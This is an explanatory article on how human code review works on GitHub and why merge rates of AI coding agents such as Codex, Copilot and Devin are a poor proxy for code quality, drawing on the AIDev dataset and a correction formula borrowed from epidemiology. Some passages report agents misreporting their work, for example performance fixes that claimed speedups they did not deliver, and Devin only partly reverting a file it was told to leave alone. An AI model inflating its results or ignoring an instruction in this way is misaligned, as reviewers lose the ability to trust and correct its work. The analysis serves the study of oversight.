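# Human code review and what merge rates say about AI coding agents

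## How a code change is reviewed and counted as merged

A coding agent is an AI system that edits code, runs tools and prepares a change to a program with little step-by-step direction. Researchers have mostly studied five: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, GitHub's Copilot coding agent, Cursor and Devin. By the summer of 2025 these agents had proposed hundreds of thousands of changes to public software projects. They are often judged by their merge rate, the share of those changes that the projects accepted. This measure is appealing because it is based on real work and anyone can compute it from public records. But a person or a rule has to allow each merge, and the merge rate doesn't measure how carefully anyone reviewed the change.

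Most of the public records come from GitHub, a site where developers keep a project's code in a shared repository and work on it together. Someone who wants to change the project normally opens a pull request, which submits a proposed change for review. The main part of a pull request is the diff, the lines that the change adds and removes. A maintainer, who has authority to accept or refuse changes, can then merge the pull request, which makes the change part of the project, or close it without merging.

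### From issue to merge

Copilot is a good example because GitHub both sells the agent and publishes the rules it works under. A Copilot pull request usually begins with an issue, a short report of a bug or missing feature. A maintainer assigns the issue to Copilot, which writes the code and opens the pull request, as *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) describes. (Devin receives tasks through Slack or a web page, while developers start Codex, Cursor and Claude Code themselves, often from a terminal or an editor.) The work arrives as commits, saved sets of edits that each have a date and an author.

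Next, many projects run automated tests on each pull request. On GitHub, a service called GitHub Actions can run these checks. It doesn't run them on Copilot's pull requests until a person presses a button to allow it, but GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced in March 2026 that administrators can remove this step. Each check's result appears on the pull request's page, and administrators can require particular checks for merging. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a result of "successful", "skipped" or "neutral" satisfies this requirement, so a pull request can meet it without every test having run.

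Copilot then requests a review, which anyone with read access to the repository can give. According to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*, the reviewer can leave a general comment, approve the change, or request changes before it goes further. The pull request's timeline records the decision and the reviewer's name, but not how long the reviewer spent on the diff or whether they opened it.

A project does not have to require approval. If administrators do require it, a set number of people with write or admin permission must approve the change, according to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* adds that an approval from the person who asked Copilot for the work does not count. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* announced in September 2026 that GitHub's automated reviewer can also approve changes if administrators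 turn the feature on.

If a reviewer asks for changes, the pull request is revised and reviewed again. Copilot revises its work only when someone with write access mentions it by name in a comment, a restriction GitHub introduced in August 2025 (*Copilot coding agent*, 2025). The revisions are added as new commits, and a project can choose to have new commits cancel earlier approvals.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) gives an example of this back-and-forth from a Python project called instructor. Devin had changed a file that the maintainer wanted left alone. The maintainer wrote, "Don't edit this file at all". Devin's next revision undid only part of the change, so the maintainer wrote again, "you still edited the file, just revert the whole thing". The pull request was merged only after Devin had done so. The reviewer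 changed what was merged, but a merge rate counts this pull request the same as any other merged one.

A Codex pull request in another project, Kiln, addressed a narrow test configuration issue. It passed all 14 automated checks and was merged within about a day, with no recorded discussion by human reviewers. Somebody may have read it carefully and found nothing to say, but the record doesn't show whether anyone did.

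Approval and merging can each happen without the other. Approval is a reviewer's opinion that the change is ready, while merging adds the change to the project. Normally a person with write access merges it, although GitHub also lets a project set a pull request to merge automatically once it meets every requirement.

Closing a pull request without merging it doesn't show why it was rejected. The maintainer may have found a bug, a colleague may have fixed the same thing first, or nobody may want the feature any more. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues cite a study by Peralta and colleagues, who manually read 717 agent-authored pull requests and attributed only 35.7% of the rejections to the agent failing to complete its task correctly.

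Abandonment is harder to detect because GitHub has no status for it. A forgotten pull request stays open until somebody closes it, so researchers have to infer abandonment from inactivity. Another Codex pull request at Kiln stayed open for about five weeks. The developer who had been repairing it noted that "Codex did a decent job, but I had to fix a lot", and eventually closed it unfinished, so it counts as a rejection in the statistics.

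### The AIDev dataset

Much of the research on agents' merge rates draws on one collection of GitHub records called AIDev. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) described a first version with 456,535 pull requests, gathered up to 22 June 2025. The current version, documented in *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), holds 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories and stops at 1 August 2025.

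Most later studies use a smaller curated part of the dataset, with 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories that have more than 100 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). For this part, the dataset also includes reviews, comments, commits, diffs and timelines, so researchers can reconstruct the steps above for each pull request. Codex accounts for 21,799 of these pull requests, or about 65%, and Claude Code for only 459, so an average over "AI agents" in the curated set largely reflects Codex.

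No field on GitHub reliably marks a pull request as an agent's work, so Li and colleagues searched for traces that the tools usually leave. Codex, Copilot and Cursor put their own names at the start of the name of the branch (the separate line of work that holds a change). Devin posts from its own bot account. For Claude Code, the researchers searched the pull request's text for the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude". *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) points out that only Copilot and Devin have their own bot accounts. The other three agents post under the name of the developer who started them, so a developer who renames the branch or deletes the line will look like the sole author.

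That kind of error turned up in the dataset's comparison group of human-authored pull requests. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) removed 1,044 pull requests that had come from automated accounts or AI agents, which left 5,574. Authorship has also become harder to assign since AIDev closed. A developer can now have Copilot add commits to an existing pull request (GitHub, *Ask @copilot to make changes to a pull request*, 2026), and it is unclear whether the merge should count as the developer's or Copilot's.

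AIDev is also limited by when it was collected. Collection stopped eleven weeks after Codex became public, so the dataset contains nothing from later models. Researchers still use it. For example, *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (October 2026) takes its 465 pull requests from AIDev.

### Working out a merge rate

A merge rate is the number of merged pull requests divided by the number counted, and the main difficulty is deciding which ones to count. Pull requests that are still open have no outcome yet. Counting them treats them as failures, which unfairly lowers the rate of an agent that submitted its work just before the data ended. Excluding them can also bias the rate, because the ones that stay open may be the difficult ones or those that nobody wanted to review.

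Whether open pull requests are counted can change how agents rank. In their 2025 paper, Li and colleagues reported that projects had merged 48.9% of Devin's pull requests and 38.2% of Copilot's. The merged and rejected shares in their table leave out under 3% of Devin's pull requests but nearly 30% of Copilot's, which were presumably still open. Counting only closed pull requests puts Copilot ahead, at 54.3% to Devin's 50.3%.

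Mazloomzadeh and colleagues counted only closed pull requests. They took the Python repositories in AIDev with at least 100 stars, extended the records to 20 November 2025, and ended with 9,428 agent-authored pull requests in 489 repositories. The table compares their results with the 2025 ones. The closed-only column for 2025 and the raw column for 2026 are calculated from the published counts and shares.

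| Author | Li and colleagues, 2025: merged, % of all | Li and colleagues, 2025: merged, % of closed | Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, 2026: merged, % of closed | Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, 2026: adjusted % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 65.3 | 75.4 | 90.0 | 73.5 |
| Claude Code | 52.5 | 61.6 | 75.8 | 84.3 |
| Copilot | 38.2 | 54.3 | 69.4 | 59.6 |
| Cursor | 51.4 | 70.5 | 53.8 | 63.9 |
| Devin | 48.9 | 50.3 | 37.8 | 43.0 |
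| Humans | 76.8 | 82.7 | about 85 | not estimated |

The two studies cover different repositories (Li and colleagues used only those with 500 stars or more, in any language), so a rise in an agent's merge rate from one study to the other is not evidence that the agent improved.

The last column needs some explanation. A raw rate gives every pull request the same weight, so a few repositories that merge one agent's work by the hundred can dominate it. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model in which each repository has its own general readiness to merge:

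logit P(merged) = β₀ + β(agent) + β(period) + u(repository)

The logit is the logarithm of the odds of a merge, and the last term raises or lowers those odds for each repository. The adjusted figure is the model's estimate for an agent in a repository of average readiness. After adjustment, Codex falls from 90.0% to 73.5%, Claude Code rises from 75.8% to 84.3%, and Cursor overtakes Copilot. Both reversals are uncertain because the adjusted gap between Codex and Claude Code is not statistically significant (p = 0.18) and the gap between Cursor and Copilot is even smaller. But Codex's drop of more than sixteen points suggests that its raw rate depends considerably on which repositories developers used it in.

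The same study compared merge times for 2,275 merged agent-authored pull requests and 2,275 merged human ones from the same repositories and periods. The agents' pull requests were merged slightly faster on average. In a random pair with one from each group, the agent's would have been merged faster about 57% of the time (Cliff's delta of −0.146, which counts as negligible). Only Codex and Copilot individually showed a difference larger than negligible. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest that agents' pull requests merge faster because agents get narrower and better-defined tasks, which is plausible. Time to merge also includes both the hours a pull request spent waiting and the minutes somebody spent reading it, so it is a poor measure of how carefully the code was reviewed.

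### Merged work as evidence of performance

Researchers and companies nonetheless use such figures to judge the agents. In July 2025, Li and colleagues took the agents' lower acceptance rates as a sign of "quality gaps" between their work and that of human developers. A year later, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues wrote that Claude Code's higher merge rate suggested stronger performance even in complex projects.

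Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay on how much AI now speeds up the company's own research, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May. A footnote defines this as a share of the lines that went into production. The figure is not a merge rate, because it covers only merged code and excludes whatever reviewers rejected.

Suppose reviewers merge 400 of an agent's 1,000 proposed changes and 100 changes of the same size from engineers. The agent has written 80% of the merged code with a merge rate of 40%. If it had proposed only 400 changes and reviewers had merged them all, its share would still be 80%. The figure therefore measures how much of the merged code Claude wrote, not how often reviewers rejected its changes.

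Anthropic bases its case for the code's quality on that number, a falling rate of corrections by its staff, and the view of many staff, though not all, that Claude's code is now about as good as human code. According to the essay, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge, and human review has become a bottleneck.

Every change in the numerator of a merge rate or a share of merged code got past whatever review the project had. In AIDev's curated set, Duma and colleagues found no recorded review for 61.4% of the agent-authored pull requests. A 90% merge rate for an agent's changes therefore doesn't show how much the reviewer contributed. A maintainer may have read every line and sent the bad changes back, or the developer who launched the agent may have merged its changes after seeing the tests pass.

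## Why one merge rate can describe very different agents

A short argument explains why a merge rate can't stand in for the quality of an agent's work. Quality here means the agent's acceptable share, the proportion of its submitted changes that a careful, well-informed reviewer of that project would accept. The argument has four premises:

1. Every merge needs a decision by a reviewer, or by a rule that somebody set up.
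2. Careful attention is limited.
3. When attention gets scarcer, reviewers merge a different share of the acceptable changes, of the faulty ones, or of both.
4. Later events do not fully correct the resulting errors.

If all four hold, a merge rate alone does not show what share of an agent's work is acceptable. Agents of very different quality can have the same merge rate, and an agent's rate can vary widely between projects.

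Merging requires a decision almost by definition, and the claim that reviewers have limited attention is empirical but hardly controversial. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer had asked engineers to double their merged pull requests with AI. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%.

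The premise that most needs evidence is that scarcer attention changes what gets merged, and this company's records don't settle it. Its merge rate stayed roughly flat while review thinned out. Perhaps the reviewers' comments had rarely affected their decisions, so it made little difference when they stopped writing them. Or perhaps they were merging more faulty changes and something else kept the merge rate from rising. He et al. write that the merge rate "says little about quality" once review has become lenient or automated. Attention can also increase. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the no-review rate for agents' pull requests fell from over 50% in the months after May 2025 to roughly 12% by February 2026, slightly below the human rate. An agent's merge rate from early in that period therefore reflects a different kind of review from one measured at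 the end.

The premise about later events is also partly true by definition, since a merged pull request still counts toward the merge rate even if somebody reverts it (undoes the change) the next day. Whether reverts and repairs reveal most of the mistakes is an empirical question. At the company He and colleagues studied, reverts did not rise as a share of pull requests, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but these measures miss defects that nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain.

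A wrongly rejected change leaves even less of a trace, because it never runs in the project. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for both kinds of error among agents' attempts to make software faster. They re-ran 23 rejected changes and found that the claimed improvement held for 6. Of 30 merged changes, 18 delivered the claimed improvement, 3 delivered less than claimed, and 9 brought no significant gain or made things worse. The test of the rejected changes was a small pilot with three runs each, and a change that makes a program faster isn't always acceptable. Still, the results suggest that reviewers make errors in both directions and that project records don't show them.

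### The formula

Suppose an agent submits N changes and the project decides on all of them. Let q be the agent's acceptable share, s the share of acceptable changes that the project merges, and f the share of faulty changes that it merges all the same. There are then qN acceptable changes, of which the project merges a share s, and (1 − q)N faulty ones, of which it merges a share f. Adding the two groups and dividing by N gives the merge rate M:

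M = q·s + (1 − q)·f

The right-hand side can also be written as f + q(s − f). Solving for q gives

q = (M − f) / (s − f)

Public records give only M, which leaves one equation with three unknowns. The difference s − f measures how well the reviewers separate acceptable changes from faulty ones. If it is zero, they merge both kinds at the same rate, M equals that rate whatever the agent submitted, and the formula for q becomes zero divided by zero. For example, a reviewer who merged 70% of pull requests at random would give every agent a merge rate of about 70%.

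M puts some limits on the unknowns, because it must lie between f and s. Suppose reviewers merge every acceptable change (s = 1) and the merge rate is 90%. The agent's share of acceptable changes is then 90% if they merge none of the faulty changes, 80% if they merge half of them, and 50% if they merge four in five.

### An invented example

In this hypothetical example, two agents submit changes to the same three teams. Half of the weaker agent's changes are acceptable, compared with 80% of the stronger agent's. The careful team merges 90% of acceptable changes and 10% of faulty ones. The hurried team skims the changes and merges most of them. The overloaded team closes much of its queue unread, so it rejects many acceptable changes along with the faulty ones.

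| Team | s | f | Weaker agent (q = 0.5): merge rate | Weaker agent: faulty share of merges | Stronger agent (q = 0.8): merge rate | Stronger agent: faulty share of merges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.90 | 0.10 | 50% | 10% | 74% | 2.7% |
| Hurried | 0.95 | 0.50 | 72.5% | 34.5% | 86% | 11.6% |
| Overloaded | 0.40 | 0.05 | 22.5% | 11.1% | 33% | 3.0% |

The weaker agent's merge rate ranges from 22.5% to 72.5%, although its work is the same each time. The stronger agent's merge rate with the careful team is 74%, almost the same as the weaker agent's 72.5% with the hurried team. But out of 1,000 submissions from each agent, the careful team merges 720 acceptable changes and 20 faulty ones from the stronger agent, while the hurried team merges 475 acceptable changes and 250 faulty ones from the weaker agent. Faulty changes therefore make up 2.7% of the stronger agent's merges and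 34.5% of the weaker agent's.

The stronger agent can also have the lower merge rate. The overloaded team merges 33% of the stronger agent's changes, while the careful team merges 50% of the weaker agent's.

A merge rate can also stay flat while review deteriorates. If 80% of the changes a team receives are acceptable (q = 0.8), and it merges 95% of those (s = 0.95) and 20% of the faulty ones (f = 0.2), its merge rate is 80%. If q then drops to 0.7 and f rises to 0.45, the merge rate is still 80%, but the faulty share of merged changes rises from 5% to about 17%.

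### The same correction in epidemiology

Epidemiologists have long faced a version of this problem when they want to know how common a disease is but only have results from a test that makes mistakes. Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) showed that the proportion of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common the disease is, and gave a correction now known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

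Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it in the same way as the merge formula. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. The estimate is

true share = (positive share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If we treat a merge as a positive test and an acceptable change as a true case, sensitivity is s and specificity is 1 − f. Substituting these gives (M − f)/(s − f). The denominator, s − f, is called Youden's J in diagnostic testing, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes.

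The correction can be large. In a survey that Edwards and colleagues use as an example, 12 of 225 pregnant participants in East Africa (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for a sensitivity of 0.941 and a specificity of 0.969 lowers the estimate to 2.4%. Its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mostly because specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV. A merge rate corrected with values of s and f from a handful of test cases would be imprecise for the same reason.

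Poor review also makes the estimate less precise, even if s and f are known exactly. The standard error of q is the standard error of M divided by s − f. With 400 pull requests from the weaker agent, the standard error of q is about 3 percentage points for the careful team and about 6 for the overloaded one. If the assumed f is above the observed merge rate but below s, the estimated acceptable share is negative. Edwards and colleagues treat impossible results like this as a sign that the assumed error rates are wrong for the data.

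The analogy is weaker when it comes to estimating s and f. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a language model that judged whether pairs of items from scientific peer reviews were similar. The researchers measured the model's error rates on 164 pairs and had to assume that the rates stayed constant across 65,704 pairs. That assumption is fairly reasonable for one model doing one narrow job, but much less so for people reviewing code, because the argument here depends on their error rates changing with their workload. Researchers could estimate s and f by giving reviewers patches of known quality, but the estimates would apply only to similar reviewers under similar pressure.

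### Three hard cases

If a team approves everything, s and f are both 1, so every agent has a merge rate of 100% and the rate carries no information about any of them.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) studied pull requests that people had produced with AI and found that 79.0% of the merged ones had no review or comment from anyone but the contributor. The contributors may still have checked the code themselves. For example, a developer may run an agent five times, discard four bad attempts and open a pull request for the fifth. If contributors check their work this way, a project could merge every pull request it receives and still end up with good code. Its 100% merge rate would not reflect that checking, because the discarded attempts would not be counted in the denominator.

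Leaving out pull requests that nobody else reviewed or commented on changes the published comparisons considerably. On AIDev's full curated set, *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) gives merge rates of 82.59% for Codex and 43.04% for Copilot. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) covers only closed pull requests, in repositories with permissive licences, that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on. It gives rates of 77.9% for Codex and 68.0% for Copilot, so the gap narrows from about 40 points to about 10. These filters removed about 91% of Codex's pull requests but only 56% of Copilot's. Dropping open pull requests explains part of Copilot's rise but can't explain Codex's fall, because removing undecided cases can only raise a merge rate. The most likely explanation for the fall is that many of Codex's merged pull requests had drawn no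 outside response.

A project that bans agents is the opposite case. Both s and f are 0, so the merge rate is 0% however good the agent is. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a similar problem with an automated judge that was supposed to catch failures by AI transaction agents. In one batch the judge flagged nothing, and because it was known to miss most failures, the Rogan–Gladen correction could not recover how many there had been. Bans probably had little effect on the 2025 merge rates, because *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* found that only 7 of 316 repositories had any stated policy towards agents' contributions in force. But in a study that pools projects with and without bans, an agent used more often in projects with bans would have a lower merge rate than an equally good agent used elsewhere.

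Even knowing s and f exactly doesn't solve the problem of an agent given only easy tasks. The formula recovers the acceptable share of what the agent submitted, and that share depends on which tasks the agent was given. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that agent A produces acceptable work on 95% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, while agent B manages 90% and 50%, so A is better at both. If developers give A 80% hard tasks and B 80% easy ones, A's acceptable share is 67% and B's is 82%. The careful team will then merge about 64% of A's changes and 76% of B's.

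Pinna and colleagues found signs of this in the real data. Projects merged 82.1% of documentation changes but 66.1% of new features, and developers gave the agents different mixes of work. Bug fixes made up 41.6% of Copilot's pull requests, while new features made up 52.5% of Claude Code's. Devin had a lower overall merge rate than Codex (61.6% against 77.9%), but a higher merge rate for changes to tests (64.7% against 59.6%).

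Pinna and colleagues recommend comparing agents within each type of task, which is better than comparing totals but isn't a full solution. "Bug fix" covers both a typo in an error message and a fault that three engineers have failed to find. Pinna and colleagues also point out that documentation may have a higher merge rate because people review it less strictly, in which case the difference between tasks is partly a difference in s and f. Only 6 of their 64 comparisons between two agents on one type of task remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

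### Keeping the reviewers fixed

There is a good reply to all of this. Someone choosing between two agents doesn't need to know s and f, or even either agent's acceptable share. They only need to know which agent is better, and for that they can give both agents tasks at random and put the results before the same reviewers. If s and f are the same for agents A and B, subtracting one merge rate from the other gives

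M(A) − M(B) = [q(A) − q(B)] · (s − f)

As long as the reviewers do better than chance (s > f), the agent with the higher expected merge rate also has the higher acceptable share, even if the reviewers are hurried or harsh. This seriously limits the argument, which rules out inferring quality from a single merge rate but not learning from merge rates in a well-designed comparison.

The size of the difference in merge rates still depends on the reviewers. In the invented example, the two agents' shares of acceptable pull requests differ by 30 percentage points. Their merge rates differ by 24 points when the careful team reviews their work, 13.5 with the hurried team and 10.5 with the overloaded team. Weak review therefore makes a real difference look smaller, so detecting it takes more pull requests.

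The experiment also has to assign tasks to agents at random, before anyone has seen either agent's output, and send every result to review. Otherwise, a developer who discards one agent's bad drafts will raise its merge rate. The agents also shouldn't compete for the same reviewers' time. If agent A's long, confusing changes tire the reviewers, they may review agent B's work less carefully.

Existing public data fall well short of this. In one analysis in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, 285 of the 392 repositories had pull requests from only one agent, so pooling them can't separate the agent's effect from the repository's. The other 107 had pull requests from several agents, which allows comparison within a repository, but the tasks weren't randomly assigned. The repository does seem to matter. Qi and colleagues found that acceptance of agents' performance fixes ranged from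 33% to 84%, depending on how often the repository had previously merged agents' other pull requests. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' adjusted rates account for some of the differences between repositories, but the agents' tasks still differ.

The hardest condition to meet is that s and f must not differ by agent. One reason they might differ is the reviewer's opinion of the author. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, tested this on 447 software engineers at Microsoft. Each engineer reviewed the same four pieces of code, which were randomly labeled as written by a junior or senior author, with or without AI.

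The AI label had no detectable effect on ratings of the author's competence (−0.034 on a standardised scale, 95% confidence interval −0.130 to +0.061). Labelling the author as senior raised the same ratings by 0.178. Butler and colleagues contrast the AI label result with earlier work, including a study at a Chinese technology company in which reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent. Reviewers who had not taken up AI themselves drove that effect. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment that labelled human-written code as a language model's work, reports in its title that such labels changed how long people looked at the code but not how closely they scrutinised it.

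The Microsoft result is only partly reassuring. Nearly all the engineers there used AI to write code, and the label described a human author who had used a tool. The engineers gave ratings rather than deciding whether to merge changes, and nobody tested whether they would treat changes from Codex and Devin differently.

Even if an experimenter hid the agents' names, their pull requests would still look different. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that, of five agents, only Codex often used headings and lists in its descriptions, while Cursor's descriptions were notably polite and Claude Code's were long. Reviewers responded faster to more structured descriptions, but this is only a correlation, and simpler changes may just be easier to describe neatly. If descriptions do affect reviewers, a clear one may help them judge the code correctly,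 which raises s and lowers f, or it may make good and bad code alike more persuasive, which raises both.

Even a reviewer who saw only the code could have a different f for each agent, because f is an average over different kinds of fault. Suppose half of each agent's changes are acceptable, and the reviewers merge 90% of those. The first agent's faulty changes mostly crash, so the reviewers merge only 10% of them. The second agent's faults are subtle, so the reviewers merge 40% of its faulty changes. The first agent's merge rate is then 50% and the second's is 65%, because the second agent's mistakes are harder to spot. Random assignment and identical reviewers don't prevent this. To detect it, someone has to re-examine the changes more carefully than the original reviewers did.

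### Whether "acceptable" has one meaning

So far we have assumed that each change is either acceptable or not. That is often true. Code that deletes users' files when they asked to save them, for example, is unacceptable anywhere. But two reviewers can both read a change properly and still disagree about it. *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (2021) describes a patch to Qt, a toolkit for building applications, that one reviewer approved (+2) and another blocked (−2) because they thought it should cover more. They argued about its scope for five days without agreeing, and the author abandoned the patch a month later. It's hard to say whether that patch belongs in the numerator of q.

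Whether a project accepts a pull request also depends on things outside the code. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports that projects accepted 83.8% of agents' pull requests and 91.0% of human ones. It attributes most of the agents' rejections to the project's circumstances rather than to flaws in the code. For example, another developer had already made the change, or someone had opened the pull request only to test something.

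A researcher can define "acceptable" in two ways in such cases. If it means that the project should merge the change, the redundant fix lowers q, although the agent did what somebody asked. If it means only that the code is correct, q is closer to a measure of the agent's skill, but a careful reviewer who rightly rejects the duplicate lowers s. The formula works with either definition, as long as q, s and f all use the same one. Researchers often can't tell from the records whether a rejected fix was redundant or faulty. Qi and colleagues found no stated reason for 61% of the rejections in their sample.

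Since standards differ, q is best understood as describing an agent, a set of tasks and a project together. An agent that writes quick, plain code may have a high acceptable share in a start-up's prototype and a low one in a medical device, and neither figure is its true quality. A researcher can still compare agents fairly within each project and then average the differences. Averaging the raw shares instead would mix the projects' standards with the agents' abilities.

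Disagreement between careful reviewers also limits how precisely anyone can measure q. Qi and colleagues found that 14 of the 30 merged performance fixes they re-ran changed how the program behaved on inputs that its tests didn't cover. Maintainers who promise their users stable behaviour might reject all 14, while others might accept them for the extra speed.

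## What reviewers did before agents' changes were merged or closed

The argument so far assumes that a reviewer, or a rule that somebody set up, decides every merge. GitHub's records partly support this. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) followed 29,585 of AIDev's agent-authored pull requests from opening to merging or closing. Human accounts made nearly all the merges, and automated accounts merged fewer than 0.1% of the pull requests from Copilot, Cursor and Devin. But GitHub records which account made a merge, not who decided on it. An automated account may merge a change because a maintainer has just approved it or because an administrator set up a rule months ago.

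Researchers therefore have to work from GitHub's records, which can't establish that nobody examined a change. A change with no recorded review may still have been reviewed, for example by a maintainer who read the diff in their own editor before merging it. A recorded review may also have no comment, since a maintainer can click "approve" without writing anything. If they never opened the diff, the change has arguably had no review despite the record.

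### Why projects rejected agents' changes

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on rejections. The researchers started with 11,048 closed agent-authored pull requests from AIDev repositories with at least 500 stars, of which 6,774 had been merged and 4,274 rejected. They removed 1,249 that only bots had reviewed and described the other 9,799 as "human-reviewed".

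That description is too strong. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) breaks down by agent what appear to be the same 6,774 merged pull requests. Comparing the two sets of counts suggests that the filter removed 589 of Copilot's merges, 6 of Cursor's and none from the other three agents, including Codex. Chung and Hassan found that 76.5% of Codex's pull requests were merged or closed with no review or review request on record, so a filter that removed every pull request without a human comment would have removed many of them. The 9,799 must therefore include many pull requests that nobody commented on.

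From this set, Peralta and colleagues read 353 rejected pull requests and 364 merged ones. Two people classified each independently and agreed closely on the rejections (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They counted a rejection as an agent failure if there was a visible technical sign, such as a failing test or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. 126 rejections (35.7%) met this criterion. Another 110 (31.2%) had workflow causes, such as duplicating other work, going inactive, or being only a test of the tool. The remaining 117 (33.1%) had no visible reason, often because somebody had closed them without commenting.

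Projects rejected 36.9% of the 9,799 pull requests. Multiplying this by 35.7%, the share of rejections caused by visible agent failures, gives a rough estimate that 13% of all the pull requests were rejected for this reason. The figure rises to 25% if every unexplained rejection was also the agent's fault. The table shows the same estimates for each agent except Claude Code, which had only eight rejections in the sample. The total includes those eight.

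| Agent | Rejected, % of closed | Agent failure, % of rejections read | Workflow cause, % | No visible reason, % | Visible agent failure, % of closed | With unexplained cases added, % of closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 29.0 | 47.8 | 16.8 | 35.4 | 13.8 | 24.1 |
| Copilot | 41.3 | 33.3 | 29.8 | 36.8 | 13.8 | 29.0 |
| Cursor | 28.6 | 68.2 | 4.5 | 27.3 | 19.5 | 27.3 |
| Devin | 46.4 | 24.2 | 45.1 | 30.7 | 11.2 | 25.5 |
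| All | 36.9 | 35.7 | 31.2 | 33.1 | 13.2 | 25.4 |

Devin's rejection rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.0% for Codex. Nearly half of Devin's rejections had workflow causes, so visible agent failures made up 11.2% of its closed pull requests, compared with 13.8% of Codex's. The samples are too small to show that Codex failed more often, but they suggest that most of the 17-point gap in rejection rates came from something other than visible agent failures.

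The 13% and 25% are only rough limits. A pull request may go inactive because a maintainer thought it was poor and didn't want to spend time saying so, and a test may fail because the project's own test suite is unreliable. Both figures also leave out faulty changes that reviewers merged. In the merge formula's notation, visible agent failures estimate (1 − q)(1 − f), the share of submissions that were faulty and reviewers caught. If reviewers merged half of the faulty changes, catching faults in 13% of submissions would mean that 26% were faulty.

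Rejection rates also don't measure how much work reviewers put into changes before rejecting them. Peralta and colleagues describe a Copilot pull request to Microsoft's dotnet/aspire project that maintainers closed after a long discussion, several commits and multiple runs of the automated tests. It counts as one rejection, the same as a pull request that somebody closed immediately.

### What reviewers changed before merging

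Peralta and colleagues read 364 merged pull requests. In 288 (79.1%), they found no feedback loop, meaning that no reviewer had added commits or received a revision they had asked for. In 28 (7.7%), the agent revised its work after a reviewer's feedback, and in another 28, a reviewer added commits. The evidence for the other 20 was missing or ambiguous.

The 79.1% can include merges that were reviewed, because a reviewer who reads a good change and merges it has no reason to start a feedback loop. Visible reviewer involvement varied widely between agents. Reviewers had given feedback or added commits in 29 of Copilot's 49 merged pull requests (59.2%) and 25 of Devin's 107 (23.4%), but in only 1 of Codex's 167, 1 of Cursor's 33 and none of Claude Code's 8.

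Merge rates count a change that a reviewer repaired the same as one that needed no repair. For example, in one Copilot pull request to primer/view_components, a reviewer added corrective commits and merged the result without any further revision by Copilot. Such repairs usually concerned missing tests, the configuration of automated checks or the project's conventions, not the main function of the code. Whether the original submission was acceptable depends on how strictly "acceptable" is defined. If a project would have refused the change without the missing tests, the submission was unacceptable until the reviewer added them.

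Copilot's merge rate among the 9,799 pull requests is 58.7%. If we adjust for repairs by removing merges with reviewer feedback or commits, at the rate found in the sample, it drops to about 24%, while Codex's rate barely changes from 71%. Ranking the agents by these adjusted rates would be unfair, because Copilot works in an open pull request where anyone can watch and correct it, while developers using Codex can discard bad attempts before they open one. Some of the difference between the two agents therefore comes from where the corrections happened.

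How much human revision researchers find also depends on what they count. According to Qi and colleagues' summary of *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, projects merged most of the Claude Code pull requests in that study, but nearly half of those merges followed human revision. Peralta and colleagues found no reviewer involvement in Claude Code's merged pull requests, though they had only eight. They looked for reviewers' feedback and commits, so they may not have counted revisions by the developers who ran Claude Code.

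Takerngsaksiri and colleagues studied a narrower group of pull requests: merged ones that agents had opened to fix earlier agent-authored changes. They classified the commits added between the first version and the merge. On average, agents wrote 87.4% of these commits, and in 76.4% of the pull requests agents wrote all of them. In the rest, at least one commit had a different author, who may have been a reviewer or the developer running the agent.

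Even when reviewers do comment, they may not check the most important claim. Qi and colleagues describe a pull request to the scheduling program cal.com in which Devin claimed to have cut a calculation from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds. Three minutes after the pull request opened, a maintainer suggested a stricter time limit for the new performance test. A second maintainer formally approved the change about an hour later, and the first one merged it. Nobody reported repeating the measurement, even though the change was well reviewed by the standards of these datasets.

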